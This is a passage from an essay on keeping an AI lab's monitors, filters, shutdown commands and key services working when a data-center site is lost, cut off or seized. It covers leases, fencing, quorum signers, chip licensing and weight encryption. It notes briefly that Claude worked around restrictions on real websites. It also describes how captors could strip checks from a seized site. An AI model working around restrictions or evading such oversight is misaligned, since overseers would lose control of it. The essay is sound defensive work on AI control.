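- Site B has 30,000 chips and does most of the serving.
- Site C has 10,000 chips and holds secondary serving, the backup checkpoints and the key service.

The remaining placements in the next table are also assumptions, meant to resemble what happens when each team installs its system wherever it has room. The fourth column gives the longest outage the lab would accept for each function if nothing else depended on it. The last column adjusts that limit to account for the other functions that need it. All the limits are illustrative.

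| Function | Runs at | Needs from another site | Limit by itself | Limit counting what needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | B and C, beside the models | Nothing | None while a model serves | None while a model serves |
| Staff access | B | Nothing | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| Key service | C | Nothing | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Shutdown commands | A | A staff login (B) and a signature from the key service (C) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
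| Log store | A | Network links from B and C | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Offline monitor | A | A staff login (B) to read its findings | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Account enforcement | B, with a copy of the ban list at C | Findings from the monitor (A) | 24 hours for new bans | 24 hours for new bans |
| Evaluation suite | A | A staff login (B) and keys to load a model (C) | 1 week, with no new or restored model released | 1 week, with no new or restored model released |

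Staff access has to be restored within 5 minutes, although it may look like an office convenience that can wait until the afternoon. A shutdown command must work again within 10 minutes, but it needs a login and takes 5 minutes to set up. The key service has the same 5-minute limit because it signs the command. A lab can't rebuild a login system in 5 minutes, so it needs a second copy of each service already running at another site. The log store can be down for 10 hours, which leaves time to start a replacement if the lab has prepared one.

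The table can then be turned around to show what stops when each site is destroyed.

| Function | A destroyed | B destroyed | C destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Work at B and C | Work at C | Work at B |
| Staff access | Works | **Down** | Works |
| Key service | Works | Works | **Down** |
| Shutdown commands | **Down** | **Down** | **Down** |
| Log store | **Down**; B and C can hold 12 hours of logs | Works | Works |
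| Offline monitor | **Down** | Runs, but nobody can read its findings | Works |
| Account enforcement | Old bans hold; no new ones come from the monitor | Old bans hold at C; nobody can add more | Works |
| Evaluation suite | **Down** | Runs, but nobody can start a test | Cannot load encrypted models |

Losing site A removes most of the lab's ability to review what its models have done. Site B keeps serving models with its filters working, so customers see no change. But nobody reviews B's logs, and B starts to overwrite them after 12 hours. The backup checkpoints at site C are intact, but the lab has lost the tests it would need to run before releasing a model restored from one.

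If B is lost, most customers can no longer use the service, which everyone notices. The monitor at A still raises alarms, but no one can log in to read them. An engineer who inspected A's machines would find nothing wrong with them.

C has only a tenth of the chips, so a ranking by computing capacity would put it last. If C is lost, B's servers keep running because they already hold decrypted weights in memory. But any server that restarts needs a key it cannot get, so service gradually shrinks. The lab also can't sign a shutdown command for the servers still running.

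The shutdown command fails in all three columns because it needs something from every site. If each site independently has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, a command that depends on one site has a 1% chance of failing for that reason, and a command that depends on all three has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99³). Splitting a function across several sites without duplicating any of its parts makes it less reliable than keeping it at one site.

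A lab could track this with a measurement it may already be collecting. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how well they oversee their AI agents' actions. Recalculating that figure with each site removed in turn would show how much oversight depends on that site. In the example lab, the share of serving logs that the monitor covers would drop to zero without site A.

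### Failures in which the repair needed what had broken

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers had much the same problem as the example lab's locked-out staff. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of the company's backbone network disconnected all its data centers from one another. A tool that should have stopped the command failed because of a bug. Facebook (2021) explains that its DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, withdraw from the internet when they cannot reach the data centers. They all withdrew together, even though they were still working. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that to outsiders it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from every data center at once.

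During Facebook's October 2021 outage, engineers could not reach the data centers over the normal network or the separate emergency network. Many of their repair tools also needed DNS. The company sent people to the data centers, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), employees elsewhere lost their email and could not enter their offices because their badges had stopped working. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and, as Communications of the ACM reports, ended that evening after six to seven hours.

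OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 began with an attempt to improve monitoring. The company runs hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. It installed a new service to collect measurements from each cluster's control plane, the part of Kubernetes that decides which programs run on which machines. In large clusters, thousands of machines began making resource-intensive requests to the control plane at the same time and overwhelmed it. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific Time, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, as customers began to notice. The engineers had to remove the new service, but they needed the control plane to do it. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, more than four hours after they had identified the cause.

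OpenAI had designed its serving machines to run largely without the control plane, but it had underestimated their dependence on DNS, which they used to find one another and which needed the control plane. Each machine kept recent DNS answers, so everything seemed fine for up to 20 minutes while the faulty change spread. A dependency map drawn from design documents could easily have missed this. Losing Site C's key service would likewise do no visible harm until servers restart. Finding such dependencies requires a test that switches off the supporting system for long enough that stored copies expire.

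A South Korean government data center in Daejeon caught fire on 26 September 2025 after a backup battery ignited while workers were moving the batteries. The government first counted 647 systems offline. The fire had directly damaged 96 of them, and operators shut down the other 551 to protect them from overheating. The management system that held the full list of systems was also offline. After restoring it about two weeks later, the government raised the total to 709. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, a shared drive for civil servants that held 858 terabytes of files and had no backup elsewhere. One ministry had told its staff to keep all their work there.

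A single failure can disable both a safety function and the records that would show it was missing, even when no site is lost. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors who rate model responses used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged, so no flags reached reviewers for eleven months. Anthropic could check afterward only because it had kept transcripts separately, and a later review of them found no evidence of concerning misuse.

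In these cases, a list of functions and their sites would not have been enough. The lab also needs to identify what must already be working for someone to carry out each step of the recovery plan. It should keep the inventory, the contact list and the recovery instructions where staff can read them even if every site is down, on paper if necessary.

Emergency access is harder, because anything that lets engineers in quickly may also let an attacker in. Facebook judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. AI labs have made the same choice. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. These are sensible precautions against theft, but if a lab with similar rules loses its log store, its surviving sites may be unable to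 send logs to a replacement until someone with the right permissions changes the rules. The lab can approve that one route in advance without loosening access generally. OpenAI promised a "break-glass" route to its control planes, for emergencies in which normal access has failed. Such a route needs its own login and network path, or it will fail along with the normal one.

### One central set or a full set at every site

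The simplest way to prevent all this would be to run every safety function at every site, so that any surviving site could operate without help. The distance between copies matters too. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had relied on a weaker version of this approach, with copies close enough together for one war to reach several of them.

Full copies take a lot of computing power. If the example lab's monitor uses 2,000 chips, or 2% of the total, three copies take 6%, and the copy at C takes up a fifth of that site. Copies sized for local traffic would use fewer chips but could not take over for one another. The computing power that safeguards need is a problem even before anything fails. People are harder to duplicate. A second monitor at B achieves little if the only researchers who can interpret its findings work near A and have just had to evacuate.

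Copies can also end up as different versions. If the lab fixes a filter at B but the update fails at C, a user who discovers the old weakness can keep trying until a request reaches C. Likewise, a user banned at only one site can keep trying until a request reaches another. A central set has one current version and a single record of who changed it. Updating every site at once would reduce the differences between copies, but it can also spread a faulty update everywhere. In December 2024, OpenAI's faulty change reached all its clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Having hundreds of clusters gave it little protection, since most of the large ones failed in the same way. OpenAI has since committed to more gradual rollouts. A lab that does the same will run different versions for a while, and should know which version each site has.

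The strongest objection to full copies is security. Each log store contains customers' conversations, so every additional one is another place they could be stolen from. An additional key service is worse, because if each of the three sites could release the keys on its own, a group that seized any one of them might be able to decrypt every model the lab had stored there.

The risk of duplicating safety functions varies so much between functions that it makes sense to duplicate some of them but not all. The best guide is probably what an intruder could do with the copy. Someone who captures a shutdown console can stop the service, which may hurt people who rely on it but does not give anyone an unfiltered model. Capturing the key service, however, may allow an intruder to start an unfiltered model. A lab can therefore reasonably duplicate the functions that stop or restrict a model, but should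 be much more reluctant to duplicate those that grant access. This reasoning is an inference, and no published framework sets it out.

For the example lab, that means keeping the filters and ban list at both serving sites and adding a shutdown console at each. Each console would have its own signing key, valid only for stop orders, and a local login that works without B's login. A second log store and a copy of the evaluation suite belong at C with the backup checkpoints. They would take up some of C's limited space, but the suite could run slowly because a week's delay is tolerable. A small monitor at C could read the most serious flags from B until the lab rebuilt the main monitor. The key service would also need a standby, with more protection than the other copies.

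These changes would let the lab withstand the destruction of any one site. They would help less if a severed network left B running but cut off from both A and C, because B would then have only the functions hosted there and the staff on duty.

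## Setting what a cut-off site may do on its own

While site B is cut off, it keeps running under the last instructions that reached it, even if staff at A have since banned an account, replaced a faulty filter or ordered the model to stop. In 2000 Eric Brewer conjectured that every web service spread over several machines faces a version of this problem. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Engineers call the result the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

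### The CAP theorem

The CAP theorem is that no system can be consistent, available and partition-tolerant all at once. A system is consistent if it behaves as though there were only one copy of its data, so anyone who reads a value gets the latest one written. It is available if every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets an answer. It is partition-tolerant if it keeps its other guarantees even when the network loses messages.

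To prove this, suppose the machines are split into two groups and the network loses every message between them. Someone writes a new value to the first group, and because the system is available, the write succeeds. Someone else then reads the value from the second group, which also has to answer. The second group has received nothing, so it answers as it would if the write had never happened. It returns the old value, and the system is no longer consistent. It could avoid the wrong answer only by not answering, but then the system would no longer be available. Since networks do fail, designers have to choose whether to give up consistency or availability until the network recovers.

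For a lab, the value might be whether a model may run, and the write might be an order to stop it. Site B can keep serving the model under permission that may have been withdrawn, or stop because it cannot confirm the permission. Monitoring B from site A involves the same choice. A screen at A can show B's last reported state, which may be out of date, or show nothing. Better software cannot remove this choice, although a well-designed screen would at least show how old the last report is.

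The first version of the proof assumes that machines have no clocks and so cannot distinguish a lost message from a slow one. Adding clocks doesn't make the three properties compatible, but Gilbert and Lynch show that it allows a compromise. A machine that gets no reply within a known time can detect that the message was lost and change what it does. A lab can use this to limit how long a site keeps running on an old approval.

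### Split-brain at GitHub

A partition is most damaging when both sides act as if they were in charge, a condition called split-brain. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes a brief case and its aftermath at the company, which hosts software projects. On 21 October 2018, GitHub's main East Coast data center lost its connection to the company's network hub for 43 seconds during maintenance on failing optical equipment.

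GitHub keeps several copies of each database. One copy, the primary, accepts changes, and a program called Orchestrator chooses which copy that is. When the link broke, the Orchestrator machines on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach one another. They had a quorum, the minimum number of participants that must respond before a system proceeds, so they made the West Coast copies primary. Once the link returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast, but the East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast. Each coast now had changes the other lacked, and GitHub could not switch back without losing some.

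By the time engineers were working on a fix, the West Coast had accepted nearly 40 minutes of changes. They chose to protect users' data even though recovery would take longer, so they paused some services and restored databases from backups. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break. Few changes were stranded, with 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. Orchestrator had also worked as configured. GitHub afterward planned to stop it from automatically moving a primary to another region, which gives up some availability to keep the data consistent.

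Losing contact with a site could cause worse problems than conflicting records. Suppose that AI agents at B are paying a customer's invoices when the network breaks. Staff at A assume that B has failed and restart the tasks from their last saved state. If B is still running and can still reach the bank, the customer pays twice. A quorum can decide that A should take over, but it can't make B stop, so B has to stop by itself at a time that A can work out without hearing from it.

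### Leases and fencing

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) solved this problem for shared files. A lease gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited time. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a program from a file server along with a 10-second lease. For those 10 seconds the workstation can use its own copy without checking with the server, because the server will not let anyone change the original without the workstation's approval. After that it has to check again. If someone wants to change the program and the workstation does not respond, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. The server does not need to determine whether the workstation has crashed or is merely unreachable, because the workstation's right to use the old copy has ended either way.

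The method requires a known limit on how much faster one clock can run than another, but the clocks need not show the same time of day. Clock errors are dangerous only when the holder's clock runs slow or the issuer's runs fast, because the holder may then keep using a lease that has expired by the issuer's clock. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. The holder must also allow for the time the lease took to arrive, most simply by counting from when it sent its request.

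Leases leave one gap. A program can check its lease, freeze for a minute because its machine is overloaded, and then wake up and finish an action it no longer has the right to take. Engineers close this gap with fencing, which blocks the old holder from outside. In a common form, each new lease carries a higher number than the one before:

1. B holds lease 41 and stops responding.
2. Lease 41 expires, and A takes over with lease 42.
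3. A writes to a shared database and attaches the number 42, which the database records.
4. B recovers and tries to write with the number 41.
5. The database refuses, because it has already seen a higher number.

A cruder form of fencing is to cut the old machine's power or network connection. Numbered fencing protects only systems that both sides act on. It would stop B's agents from changing a shared database, but not B from answering a nearby user's question, because the answer passes through no shared system. For ordinary serving, the lease is therefore the only safeguard.

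### A signed permission to run

A lab could apply the file-system idea of a lease to a whole site, though this isn't a documented practice at any frontier lab. The lease would be a short signed message that names the site, the model version, the kinds of work allowed, the duration and the lease number. Each server would hold the issuer's public key, which lets it check a signature but not create one. Without a valid lease, the site's control software would not start or continue work.

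Every few minutes, the site would request a new permission and send evidence that its safety functions are working, such as the versions of its filters. The issuer would also check that the site's logs are arriving and that the monitor is reading them. The issuer would not renew the permission if any function had been down for longer than the lab allows. The permission could therefore lapse even while the network connection was working, for example if the monitor at A had been down for too long. If the filters at B failed, B would stop serving at once, even if its permission had not yet expired.

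When the permission runs out, the site would shut down in order:

1. It withdraws the credentials that let AI agents use other systems.
2. It refuses new requests and drains the existing ones, which means letting them finish within a set time.
3. It saves its state, including logs, the progress of agents' tasks and a checkpoint of any training run.
4. It halts the remaining jobs and stays off until it receives a new permission.

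The site withdraws the agents' credentials first because an agent can do a lot in five minutes of draining. This has to work even when the site cannot reach the systems that accept the credentials, so each credential should have an expiry time no later than the site's. Sudden withdrawal could leave a task half done, such as moving a database, so the site can instruct agents to reach a safe stopping point as soon as renewals start failing.

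Suppose a permission lasts 30 minutes, the site renews it every 5 minutes, its clock may be wrong by 1%, and draining takes up to 5 minutes. The site runs unsupervised longest if the network fails just after a renewal. It then has 30 minutes left, a slow clock adds 0.3 minutes, and draining adds 5, which makes about 35 minutes. An outage is most likely to stop the site if it begins just before a renewal is due, when 25 minutes remain. Ignoring clock error, no outage under 25 minutes stops the site, provided it retries every few seconds once a renewal fails. If it retried only every 5 minutes, the permission could expire after the network recovered but before the next attempt.

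L is the length of the lease, R the time between renewals, D the draining time and e the clock error. The site can run unsupervised for at most L(1 + e) + D, and it keeps running through any outage shorter than L − R. The next table keeps R, D and e the same and changes only L.

| Lease | Longest unsupervised run | Outages that never stop the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | Under 5 minutes |
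| 30 minutes | 35 minutes | Under 25 minutes |
| 4 hours | 4 hours 7 minutes | Under 3 hours 55 minutes |

The difference between the last two columns is R + D + eL. A lab can shrink it by renewing more often and draining faster, but can't make it negative. So a site that must survive a four-hour outage must be allowed to run unsupervised for at least four hours. This is a quantitative version of the CAP theorem.

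A 30-minute lease is a reasonable starting point for a site with staff. It matches OpenAI's target for raising an alert during training, so a lab may already accept a similar delay. But the example lab allows its shutdown commands to be unavailable for only 10 minutes. Site B can meet that limit because it has its own shutdown console and people on duty to use it. An unstaffed site with the same draining time would need a lease of about 5 minutes.

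Because of the lease, everyone else also knows when they can act. A can restart B's unfinished tasks about 36 minutes after issuing B's last permission, since B will have stopped by then unless someone has tampered with it.

### Failing closed and failing open

A system fails closed if it stops when it cannot make a required check, and fails open if it carries on. A site with a 30-minute lease fails open for half an hour and then fails closed.

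Cloud companies often prefer systems to fail open, which means they keep serving requests when a check fails. On 12 June 2025 a policy update containing blank fields spread to every region of Google Cloud within seconds. It crashed Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota, and requests failed around the world. Google (2025) listed its identity and key management services among those affected, but computing resources that customers already had running stayed up. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, but full recovery in one of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. In its full report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, Google promised to rebuild Service Control in separate parts that fail open.

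Failing open is sensible for quotas, because the worst likely result is that a customer uses more than its share for a few hours. Failing open on authorization would be riskier, because a stranger might read a customer's files. Google's report does not specify which checks will fail open, but separating them would let the company choose for each one. A misuse filter is more like authorization, because a lab can't take back an answer once a user has it.

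Even where failing open is right, it becomes riskier with time. In July 2025 part of Google's network lost its control plane and kept carrying traffic along the existing routes. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, this was harmless when engineers found the cause at 7:39 a.m. Eleven minutes later the network's layout changed, the old routes no longer suited it, and customers' traffic was delayed or lost. An isolated AI site would likewise keep using an old ban list and old filters after users had found ways around them.

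Failing closed can also cause harm, as happened with Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power failure affected nearly a third of the city and darkened many traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded the usual number, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply.

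Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark traffic signals. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars.

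Waymo's cars stopped as a precaution during the blackout, but a car stopped in an intersection blocks fire engines. A model that stops while controlling equipment could do similar damage, so a lab needs to plan what state the work is left in as well as when it stops. Requests for human approval also peaked during the blackout, when staff were least able to keep up. A lab that lost a site would face the same surge if every server and agent elsewhere needed a person's permission to continue. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to ask less often. A lab could similarly decide in advance what an isolated site may do, so that nobody has to approve each case.

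An attacker who cuts a site's cable can use its model without monitoring if the site fails open, or disrupt the lab's customers if it fails closed. The lab can weigh these harms as it does when deciding whether to restore a service, so a site that serves only a weak model might as well fail open. For a more capable model, a short lease limits how long an attacker can use it unmonitored, while giving the lab some time to repair the cable before customers lose service.

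### Separate rules for different work

Most of these drawbacks vary with the kind of work, so a site needs more than one lease. The lease lengths below are illustrative.

| Work | Lease | What happens when it expires |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that can act on outside systems | 5 minutes | Credentials expire and tasks pause at a saved point |
| Training | 30 minutes | The site saves a checkpoint and pauses the run |
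| Ordinary serving | 30 minutes | The site drains requests and stops |
| Critical users | 12 hours | The limited service stops, after warnings from the first hour |

Agents get the shortest lease because the effects of their actions persist. If an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, reading the logs the next day will not undo it. Reinforcement learning in which the model uses real tools belongs in this row, even though it is a kind of training.

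Pausing other training inconveniences nobody outside the lab, but it is expensive. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, idling the 60,000 chips at site A would cost $120,000 an hour, and an overnight false alarm could cost $1 million. The lab can still resume from the checkpoint and lose little besides time. A run spread over several sites may need a different rule for the part that is cut off, because the other parts continue without it.

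Ordinary customers can wait or go elsewhere, but critical users, such as a hospital that relies on the model to sort emergency cases, may not be able to. Letting them keep the full service would turn the exception into a loophole, so their service should be limited. The site could serve only named accounts, use a less capable model that the lab would be willing to run with filters alone, and switch off agents. A 12-hour lease would let the monitor review everything later, because site B can hold 12 hours of logs at normal traffic. With fewer users, the logs would take longer to fill the space, and the lab could extend the lease if it had tested this. Critical users would also need the exception less if they had a fallback that did not depend on the lab.

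California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer than most laws to requiring something like this. Before training began, developers of the largest models would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as ceasing to train a covered model and ceasing to operate the model and all its derivatives under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down their customers' work.

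The word "control" would have made it unclear whether the shutdown duty covered a cut-off site. A lab owns the model at B but can't command it, so a lawyer could have argued either way. A lease would have made the argument less important, because the site would stop without a command. It is harder to say whether 35 minutes counts as "prompt". SB 53 has no shutdown duty.

### The issuer as a point of failure

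An obvious objection to leases is that if the issuer fails and stays down, every site stops within about 35 minutes, including those that are working properly. emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a review of the 1989 paper, points out that the paper's file server was a single machine and a single point of failure. Google's outage in June 2025 showed how far a failure in one central check can spread.

The objection is right about a single issuer, but signing a short message takes so little computing power that a lab can spread the job over several small machines far from one another, including some away from its data centers. The example lab could have five signers, one at each site and two in other countries, and require signatures from any three. If site A burned down and a network break isolated B, the signer at C and the two abroad could still renew C's permission. B could not renew its own permission,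 because it could reach only its own signer. Someone who captured a single signer could not use it to keep a stolen site running.

A quorum works only if everyone agrees on who belongs to it. In October 2020, GitHub was replacing machines in ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to agree on shared facts. It added new machines too quickly, and they elected a second leader, in effect creating a second ZooKeeper. The incident lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes (GitHub, 2020). A lab should therefore change its signers slowly, one at a time, and never while a site is missing.

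Recovery can fail too. When Google restarted Service Control in one large region, so many copies started at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Google had not made them wait for random intervals before retrying. Thousands of servers asking for new permissions after an outage could overload the signers in the same way. Gray and Cheriton described a simple precaution in 1989 for an issuer that crashes and loses its record of the leases it granted. The issuer waits for the longest term it ever granted before it gives anyone else a conflicting right.

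Even with these measures, the lease adds a new dependency and will sometimes stop a healthy site. Staff have 25 minutes to repair the signers before that can happen. A lab that can't usually repair them in that time should lengthen the lease or improve the signers before relying on them.

### Sites that are isolated on purpose

A lab never has a connection to its model on an air-gapped system, which the owner deliberately keeps off outside networks. The clearest public evidence of what a lab can do there comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It argued, among other things, that the company might disable or alter the model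 during military operations.

Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a March court filing that the company lacks "the access required to disable the technology", according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the military used a deployed model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

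In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed on the department's systems. Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it had control, but its opponent did not rebut the evidence. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts. The government version, Claude Gov, gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the scoring system can't block anything. The limits on use are purely contractual.

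The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In a parallel case under a different law, an appeals court in Washington ruled in September that the secretary had acted within the authority of the office. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither ruling changes what the company can technically do.

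If Anthropic had to renew the leases, it would hold the power that the department objected to, so on a military network the customer would have to issue them. An oversight office within the department could sign the permissions, read the risk scores and stop the model if the scoring failed. The lab could supply the software and test it before delivery, but it would depend on the customer to use it. A lab that is unwilling to depend on a customer for this has to decide that before it hands over the model, because it will have no later opportunity.

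Cutting a model off from the internet can also be a safeguard. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, from October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The model can then no longer reach outsiders, but the lab can still watch it and shut it down, whereas on the military networks the model is cut off from the lab.

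An accident at an ordinary site can cut its link to the monitoring center or its internet connection and leave the other intact. It is dangerous for the site to lose the monitoring link while its agents can still use the internet. A lab can avoid this with a local firewall that blocks the agents' internet traffic whenever the monitoring link is down. This is stricter than the 5-minute lease, and a lab might reserve it for its most capable models.

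### When someone else controls the machines

All of this assumes that the site's software works as the lab wrote it. Gray and Cheriton designed leases to handle crashes and lost messages, not machines that misbehave arbitrarily. A software lease is therefore good protection against a severed cable, but very little against skilled attackers who have seized the site and fully control its servers. They can remove the check or tamper with the clock, and the model will then run without a permission.

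Several researchers have proposed moving the check into the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (James Petrie, 2024) describes chips that stop working without an up-to-date license from a regulator. Each license is a signed file for a particular chip, and the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) checks the signature. The chip doesn't need a network connection, so someone can carry the file to an air-gapped site. A license can also allow a fixed amount of computation instead of a fixed period of use, so that turning back a clock doesn't extend the license.

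Petrie argues that manufacturers could add this to some existing chips through an update, if the chips verify their firmware, block older versions of it and have secure memory. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had these features. He concedes that without hardware changes, someone with physical access could defeat the design, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be expensive and difficult. A captor who could otherwise run a stolen model the same day might still need weeks.

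Petrie proposes the licenses as a way to enforce export controls, but the lab or its cloud provider could in principle issue them for its own sites. The main objection is that attackers would want control of a switch that can turn off every chip. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would go less far, requiring exported chips to verify their location. Offline licensing for frontier AI chips still appears to be a proposal in 2026, so a lab can't count on having it when a site is seized. Until it is available, the lab's better protection against a captor is to make sure that the weights at the site can't be read without keys held elsewhere.

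## Protecting model weights when a site is destroyed or seized

When a site loses contact, the response team needs to know which weights, keys and credentials (such as passwords, login tokens and certificates) were there, and what state they were in. Encrypted weights on a disk are useless to a captor if the key is in another country. Weights in the memory of a running server are much more exposed, because chips ordinarily need them unencrypted to run the model.

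RAND (2024), a US research organization, found in a study of weight theft that a thief with readable weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, to run the model. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A group that captures a data center also has the chips, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that anyone with access to the weights can remove most safeguards.

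| At the site | What a captor gets | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted on disk, key elsewhere | Nothing usable while the key stays secret | Withhold or destroy the key |
| Weights encrypted on disk, key stored beside them | The model | Nothing for this copy |
| Weights readable in a running server's memory | The model, if the captor can copy it before the server stops | Have the power cut, or wait for the site's lease to expire |
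| Weights in memory that the chip itself encrypts | Probably nothing at first | Refuse to release more keys |
| Credentials and signing keys | A possible way into other sites | Revoke and replace them |

In the example lab, site C is the worst one to lose to a captor, because it holds both the encrypted backup checkpoints and the key service that can decrypt them. The lab could use a method known since 1979 to split each stored key into three parts, one per site, so that any two parts recover the key and a single part reveals nothing about it. The lab could then still decrypt its models after losing one site, and capturing that site would not by itself give anyone else the stored keys.

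### The first hour

No frontier lab is known to have published a sequence for the first hour after losing a site. This one is adapted from the usual response to stolen credentials:

1. Stop releasing keys to the site, and revoke the credentials of its machines and staff. This takes seconds, the lab can undo it, and a stolen login could otherwise open other sites while the team is still working out what happened.
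2. Reject the site's identity everywhere. Revocation can miss a forgotten account, so the other sites, cloud storage and outside suppliers should refuse every connection from the lost site.
3. Replace the signing keys that were there. Machines obey messages with a valid signature, so a captor with a signing key could send them a false update or stop order.
4. Record the last confirmed state, including the time of last contact, the keys most recently released and the models loaded. Everything the lab later concludes about theft will depend on these facts, and routine processes may soon overwrite them.
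5. Call the host provider, the company that runs the building. Its staff may know whether the cause is a fire, the police or gunmen, and may be able to cut the power remotely. The lab should call a number agreed in advance, because a captor can answer the site's phones.
6. Preserve evidence. The lab stops automatic deletion of logs at its other sites and asks the provider to keep camera footage, door records and network records. Investigators will need them, and legal reporting deadlines may already be running.

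The first three steps take effect on systems outside the lost site, so they work even if the lab can't reach the site. In the third step, the surviving sites must trust the new key before they drop the old one. If the example lab loses site B, the first key to replace is the one in B's shutdown console, because a captor could use it to stop A and C. Replacing the key of B's lease signer can wait, because a captor needs three of the five signatures to renew a lease.

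Some everyday controls would make it easier to protect model weights after a site is seized. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session lasts. It also says that requests for sensitive resources are rejected, even with valid credentials, if they come from outside approved network locations. A lab's own site would normally be approved, so the team would have to remove the seized site from the list.

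An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 gives some idea of how long containment takes. A few contractors had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web, and nobody took any weights. But the access had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. A site could hold thousands of credentials, so the lab needs a prepared command that revokes them all at once.

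Sometimes a site will have lost contact only because a cable was severed. The lab then has to issue new credentials, and any server that restarted in the meantime will have stayed off because it couldn't get a key. These disruptions are minor compared with letting whoever seized a site keep their access.

### Encryption and the release of keys

Encryption at rest protects stored weights by scrambling them with a key. It works best if every site's copy has its own key, so that the lab can make the copy at B unreadable without touching the one at C. The key should leave the key service only when a server needs to load the model, and only if that server can prove what software it is running. Engineers call this proof attestation:

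1. As the server starts, its hardware records which software it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved configurations.
4. If they match, the key service sends the key in a form that only that server can read.

A lab could put its filters on the list of required software. A restored server without the right filter could not then decrypt the model, which would enforce the rule that a model never returns to service without its safeguards. The list would cover only software on the server itself, so the key service would have to check separately that the offline monitor was working.

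Confidential computing extends the protection to weights in use. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner and other software cannot read. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. Leading AI chips now support it, but outsiders cannot tell from this which labs use it across a whole site.

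Physical possession weakens some of these protections. In 2025 researchers showed that attackers with physical access could defeat confidential computing on several widely used processors, and manufacturers say their products are not designed to resist some attacks of this kind. A lab should therefore expect confidential computing to delay a skilled captor, possibly for a long time, but not indefinitely. Attestation shows what software a machine runs but can't show who has physical control of it, so the key service has to refuse keys to a captured site even if the site passes attestation.

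A site that shuts itself down when its lease expires also has to save its work without leaving it readable. It can encrypt the final checkpoint with a public key whose matching private key is held elsewhere, so the site can't read the checkpoint back after writing it.
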